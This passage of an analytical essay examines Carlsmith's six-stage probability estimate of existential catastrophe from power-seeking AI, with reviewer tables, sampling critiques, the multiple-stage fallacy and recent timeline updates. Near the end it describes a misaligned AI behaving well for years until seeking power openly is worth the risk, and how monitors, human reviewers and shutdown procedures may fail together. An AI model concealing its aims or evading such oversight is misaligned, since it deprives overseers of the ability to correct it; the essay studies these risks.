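Carlsmith gave each stage a single probability. In a footnote, he reports that low values for the stages multiply to about 1 percent and high values to about 40 percent. This is endpoint multiplication, but he doesn't list the values he used. They needn't have been extreme, because six stages at 46 percent each multiply to about 1 percent, and six at 86 percent each multiply to about 40 percent. He also tried sampling, which gave a narrower range, but he warns that it misses some correlations. His best guess varies between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about.

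None of the six values comes from a count of past events. Carlsmith says that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it, and that he is generally suspicious of such specific visions of the future. He tried to account for both in the stage values, so a reader who separately corrected for model error would partly count those doubts twice.

Carlsmith defines each value as conditional on the earlier stages and reasons accordingly, arguing for example that stage four becomes much more likely given stages two and three. Anyone reusing the chain has to keep the conditional wording, because multiplying unconditional values would understate the overall probability. Carlsmith's unconditional values would be the running products in the table, and multiplying those gives 0.003 percent. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* restates the premises as unconditional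 claims, which suits a philosophical discussion of each premise but not a calculation of their joint probability.

The total leaves out some routes to the same outcome. Someone might build APS systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy one that doesn't look attractive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He excludes catastrophes in which people misuse an AI they still control.

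Comparing the 5.1 percent with Hellman's annual figure for nuclear war is misleading, because the risk in Carlsmith's chain is close to zero until APS systems exist and could then be concentrated in a few years. Spread evenly over the 49 years from 2021 to 2070, 5.1 percent is about 0.11 percent a year, roughly a ninth of Hellman's figure.

Carlsmith also compressed the chain into three stages to check whether the number of stages affected his answer. He gave them values of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to 4.6 percent. The shorter chain doesn't require strong incentives, so its total should be at least as high as the longer chain's 5.1 percent, but the discrepancy is trivial. The near agreement is weak evidence that the number of stages made no difference, because he tried to make the two versions consistent.

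### What the reviewers thought

Twelve reviewers of the report gave their own probabilities. The table shows, in percent, the ten sets of answers that fit the six stages, ordered from the highest total to the lowest. The last row gives the medians of a group of superforecasters.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | 65 |
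| B | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11 | 12 |
| D | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 | 9 |
| E | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| F | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3 | 2 |
| G | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | None | 1.7 | 2 |
| H | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| I | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| J | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
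| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 0.2 | 1 |

Of the other two, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares gave three stages probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, for a total of more than 77 percent. The other, an anonymous reviewer, left one stage blank, may have misread another, and put the total below 0.001 percent.

Reviewer J is Thorstad, who wanted a stronger argument that AI systems would seek power as a means to other goals and doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent. Without him, the highest product in the table is still about 110 times the lowest among the reviewers. They disagree most about how difficult alignment is (stage three) and whether humanity could recover control (stage five).

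Reviewers who gave high values at one stage also tended to give high values at others. For the nine reviewers who filled in all six stages, multiplying the average stage values gives 5.6 percent, but averaging their nine products gives 11.2 percent. The first figure is lower because it leaves out this correlation between stages. Daniel Kokotajlo (Reviewer A) and Eli Lifland (Reviewer B) account for almost three quarters of the higher figure.

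The superforecasters' values come from a project that the forecasting company Good Judgment ran in 2022 and 2023. Carlsmith points out in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that multiplying their medians for each stage gives about 0.2 percent, while their median for the whole chain is 1 percent. The two can differ because the product of medians need not equal the median of the products, as with the London forecasts.

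The forecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the early stages and far more optimistic about the late ones. The product of their first three values is twice his, and the product of their last three is about a fiftieth of his. Part of the difference comes from stage six, which Carlsmith regards as largely an ethical question on which forecasters have no special skill. Leaving out that stage gives totals of 5.4 percent for him and 0.5 percent for them, which reduces the gap from a factor of 25 to a factor of ten. He moved only somewhat towards their view, because their written arguments had mostly not persuaded him and their record on such distant questions is less proven.

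The same forecasters gave a 6 percent chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI (AI with broadly human-level abilities) by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070. Dividing their 1 percent estimate for all six stages by their 80 percent for stage one gives 1.25 percent once APS systems are possible. The later deadline and the different definitions could explain some of that gap, and the rest may come from splitting the estimate into stages.

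### Two views with the same averages

The correlation in the reviewers' answers roughly doubles the average total. An invented example shows how that happens and what an analyst can do about it. Suppose someone accepts Carlsmith's values for stages one, two and six but considers two views of the other stages equally likely. The hopeful view is that alignment is fairly easy and society responds well to failures, and the grim view is that neither is true.

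| Stage | Hopeful view | Grim view | Average | Correct conditional value | Probability of the grim view once this stage has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 65% | 40% | 40% | 81% |
| 4 | 40% | 90% | 65% | 81% | 91% |
| 5 | 15% | 65% | 40% | 60% | 98% |

The averages equal Carlsmith's figures, so multiplying them gives his 5.1 percent. Calculating the total separately under each view, as with the weak and strong actors earlier, gives:

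- hopeful view: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.15 × 0.40 × 0.15 × 0.95 = 0.4 percent
- grim view: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.65 × 0.95 = 18.8 percent

The average is 9.6 percent, nearly twice the product of the averages.

The product rule still works if each stage's probability is conditioned on the earlier stages having happened. Before stage three, the two views are equally likely. Stage three has a probability of 65 percent on the grim view and 15 percent on the hopeful one, so the average of 40 percent is correct. Once stage three has happened, the probability of the grim view rises to 0.65/(0.65 + 0.15), or 81 percent. The probability of stage four is then 0.81 × 90 percent + 0.19 × 40 percent, or 81 percent. Updating again after stage four raises the probability of stage five to 60 percent. Multiplying 40, 81 and 60 percent with the three unchanged values gives 9.6 percent again.

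Carlsmith's total of 5.1 percent is right for his beliefs if his 65 and 40 percent at stages four and five already include this kind of learning. It is too low if he pictured those stages from the standpoint of 2021, without fully imagining how much worse the world would look after stage three. His comments suggest that he made the adjustment, but nobody can tell from the numbers whether he adjusted enough.

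The size of the error depends on how far apart the views are. If each view were only ten points from each average, with one at 30, 55 and 30 percent and the other at 50, 75 and 50 percent, the total would be 5.9 percent.

### Taking each stage from a different person

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest, Alex Bates tried to incorporate uncertainty into Carlsmith's model by sampling. He surveyed people interested in AI risk through online forums. Of the 42 who answered, 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's chain, except that they took the invention of AGI as given and added a stage to exclude catastrophes that people deliberately direct an AI to cause.

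Multiplying a typical answer for each stage gave 18.7 percent, a little below the 23.2 percent that respondents typically gave when asked directly. Bates then generated 5,000 synthetic forecasts by computer, each made by picking a respondent's answer to each question at random and multiplying the answers, so a single forecast could combine one person's view of alignment with another's view of control. He took the method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why we see no alien civilisations.

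About half of the synthetic forecasts were below 3 percent, and about 5 percent of them were 50 percent or higher. Bates's headline figure is 1.6 percent. He explains the low results by noting that a high probability at one stage can't make up for a low one at another. For example, four stages at 60 percent and one at 10 percent multiply to 1.3 percent, and adding a sixth stage can't raise that product even if the stage is certain to occur.

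Much of the forum discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk* was about its headline estimate of 1.6 percent. This is a geometric mean of odds, which gives very low forecasts a lot of influence. The contest asked for a probability at which one would be willing to bet, and several readers replied that this has to be the ordinary mean, which was 9.65 percent across the 5,000 synthetic forecasts. The 7.6 percent of forecasts that were above 35 percent contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to that mean, which is already more than the headline estimate.

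A reader also noticed that if the stages are sampled independently, multiplying their means gives the ordinary mean without any sampling. Bates checked and got 9.74 percent, which probably differs slightly from the sampled mean because of missing answers. Sampling therefore showed the spread of the results but could not change their mean, so the drop to 1.6 percent came from the choice of average.

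Bates only weakly preferred that average and cared more about the spread. He compared this to buying a house in an area where the average fire risk is 10 percent a year. If a builder says houses wired by a certain electrician have a 50 percent risk and the others 1 percent, the buyer should find out who did the wiring, because the two cases call for very different precautions.

That is sensible advice, but the survey doesn't supply the two kinds of house. One respondent may answer 50 percent because survival looks like a coin toss, and another because alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible, with even odds. The survey records the same number for both, even though they hold quite different views about which worlds are possible.

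Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", and the answers in his data appear to be correlated. Ten respondents gave at least one answer below 10 percent, and three of them gave three or more such answers. If the 19 low answers had been scattered at random among 42 people, the expected number of people with three or more would have been about 0.3.

In the two-view example, drawing a view independently for each of stages three to five selects the grim view at all three stages one time in eight, when it should do so half the time. This lowers the mean from 9.6 to 5.1 percent, but half of the results are below 3 percent either way. Bates's claim that a low risk is more likely than not could therefore still hold if the stages are correlated, but his method would understate the chance of a very high risk.

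The claim is more vulnerable to a few extreme answers. When a reader asked about outliers, Bates reran the analysis without the lowest tenth of answers, and the headline estimate rose from 1.6 to about 7 percent. Respondents who misunderstood a question or hadn't thought much about it could have lowered the estimate that much.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics think staged estimates go wrong before any sampling or averaging. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that people who list stages, give each a probability and multiply will usually get a final probability that is too low. For example, in August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, based on six stages with a 50 percent chance each. Trump had passed four of them by the time Yudkowsky wrote. Silver's numbers implied a 25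 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

Trump won the nomination. One upset can't refute a forecast of 2 percent, but the market price is better evidence because it shows how much traders changed their views of the later stages after the early ones. Yudkowsky gives three reasons why multiplying stage probabilities tends to miss such changes.

Silver probably conditioned his later estimates too weakly, because he pictured the struggling candidate of August 2015 instead of one who had just won four times. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know the rule adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through one. In the two-view example, an analyst has to raise the estimate for stage five from 40 to 60 percent just by imagining that stages three and four have happened.

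Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional. A reader of the exchange thought the criticism still had some merit. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3 percent chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make revival more likely. It is very hard to make this kind of adjustment across some 30 stages.

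**Missing paths.** Yudkowsky's second reason is that an outcome may not need every listed stage. Kaufman deliberately left out alternatives because he thought one path was far more likely than the rest. Carlsmith makes a similar defence. He accepts that his total is a lower bound but says he would worry much less if he learned one of his premises was false.

In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland objects to the framing of Carlsmith's estimate. Carlsmith lists what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, whereas Lifland would list what has to go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Survival then becomes the outcome with many requirements, and if it needs five things to go right and each has an 80 percent chance, its probability is 33 percent. Lifland's total for Carlsmith's six stages was 30 percent, and he put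 the risk of any AI-mediated existential catastrophe at 35 to 40 percent.

That framing has its own bias, which *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes as the mirror image of Yudkowsky's problem. Someone who lists ten independent ways to fail and gives each a modest-seeming 5 percent gets a 40 percent chance of failure. If the true figure for each is 1 percent, the answer should be just under 10 percent.

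**Reluctance to give high values.** People tend to choose probabilities near the middle, so adding stages lowers the total. Six stages at 90 percent each give a total of 53 percent, and six at 80 percent give 26 percent. Soares's total of 77 percent requires an average of about 96 percent per stage, which looks overconfident to anyone judging the stages one by one.

Kokotajlo, who raised the fallacy in his review, is a possible case. His stages multiply to 44 percent, but his stated total is 65 percent. Routes outside the chain could account for some of the difference. The other reviewers' totals closely match their products, but many probably got the total by multiplying, so the match doesn't show what they would have said if asked directly. Good Judgment asked its forecasters whether the product differed from their direct estimate and in which direction. Anyone collecting stage values should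 ask the same question.

Carlsmith had anticipated much of the criticism. He replies that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to happen, and that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. Some outcomes do require many conditions. He seems right. The product rule is a theorem, and Yudkowsky's complaint is about the numbers people put into it. Direct guesses have their own faults, and they leave readers nothing to examine.

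### When news arrives about the first stage

Conditioning also matters when an analyst updates an old estimate. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines for AI progress had shortened only slightly. Three months later they changed their minds, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In August, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4 percent.

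In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development considerably. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Either system would probably meet Carlsmith's definition of APS.

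A reader who accepts the forecast should raise stage one from 65 percent to nearly 100. If nothing else changes, Carlsmith's original total rises from 5.1 to 7.9 percent. The effect is much larger for people who had expected AI to take longer. Reviewer G, the philosopher David Wallace, had given stage one 10 percent, so raising it to nearly 100 takes his total from 1.7 to 17 percent.

But the later values were conditional on APS systems becoming possible at any time before 2070, whether in 2027 or 2065. Carlsmith's 40 percent for stage three allows for decades of alignment research, since he notes that 50 years is a long time to make progress. Arrival in 2027 would remove most of that time. He also says that faster progress gives society less chance to learn from early failures, which is relevant to stages four and five. An early arrival also leaves more years before 2070 in which things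 can go wrong.

Wallace's reasoning shows the same dependence. He suspected that people would need to understand an AI's goals to build APS systems, and that alignment would therefore be easier by the time they built them. If companies build such systems within a year or so without that understanding, his 30 percent for stage three has much less support. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher.

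Other considerations have the opposite effect. If APS systems arrive soon, they will probably resemble today's systems, and Carlsmith points out that today's systems then provide more evidence about the risk. Alarm may also lead companies or governments to respond, which may delay stage one and make stages three to five less likely. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or a substantial slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and also wants a pause.

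These effects are easy to combine in the two-view example, because news about arrival can change both the stage-one estimate and the credence in the grim view.

| Credence in the grim view | Total with stage one at 65% | Total with stage one at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 6.9% | 10.6% |
| 50% | 9.6% | 14.8% |
| 65% | 12.4% | 19.0% |

Someone who started at a total of 9.6 percent and then became certain of stage one would have to lower their credence in the grim view from 50 to 32 percent to keep the same total. If stage one is certain, the total is 0.7 percent on the hopeful view and 29 percent on the grim one, and even credence in the two gives 14.8 percent. Printing the separate figures beside the 14.8 percent shows readers what the disagreement is about, which a range around a single product would hide.

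### Where the nuclear and pandemic methods stop working

The same arithmetic works for AI takeover. An analyst can split the chain of stages by a shared cause, add the probabilities of separate routes, and multiply each expert's stage probabilities before averaging across experts. But the kind of evidence used to estimate the nuclear and pandemic values is mostly missing for AI.

The nuclear and pandemic chains began with recurring events that could be counted, such as NORAD's alarms and laboratory infections. Carlsmith's chain begins with an invention, which has no yearly rate. The risk can repeat after that, as people build more systems. Bates notes that the model implicitly treats AGI as a single system, although people who contain one system may fail to contain the next. If each of ten successive generations of AI carried an independent 5 percent chance of takeover, the total would be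 about 40 percent. If the chance depended mostly on one unknown fact, such as how hard alignment is, the total would be lower, because surviving the first few generations would be evidence that later ones were less dangerous.

The formula for failures that have never happened helps little here, because its answer depends on what counts as a chance to fail. No APS system has been deployed yet, so if only those systems count, the formula returns its starting assumption, an average of 50 percent. If 1,000 ordinary AI products that caused no catastrophe also count, the average falls to 0.1 percent, but none of those products could have taken over.

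Near misses are harder to use as well. Carlsmith expects a good number of warning incidents before any really damaging failure, and a record of them could inform stage four. It would be less useful for stage five, just as small punctures in Concorde's fuel tanks were little guide to the chance of a rupture. A clean record is also harder to interpret for an AI system than for a fuel tank. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system with long-term aims may behave well for years after deployment, until seeking power openly is worth the risk. During those years, a clean record would not distinguish it from an aligned system.

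Some stages can be measured. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes work on how reliably automated monitors detect bad behaviour by AI systems, and a plan to assess the near-term risk of losing control of frontier AI across the industry. As in Fouchier's laboratory, safeguards can fail together. An analyst who multiplies the failure rates of a monitor, a human reviewer and a shutdown procedure needs to know how often the reviewer catches what the monitor misses, and how often anyone orders a shutdown when both miss it. Testing each safeguard separately can't provide those rates.
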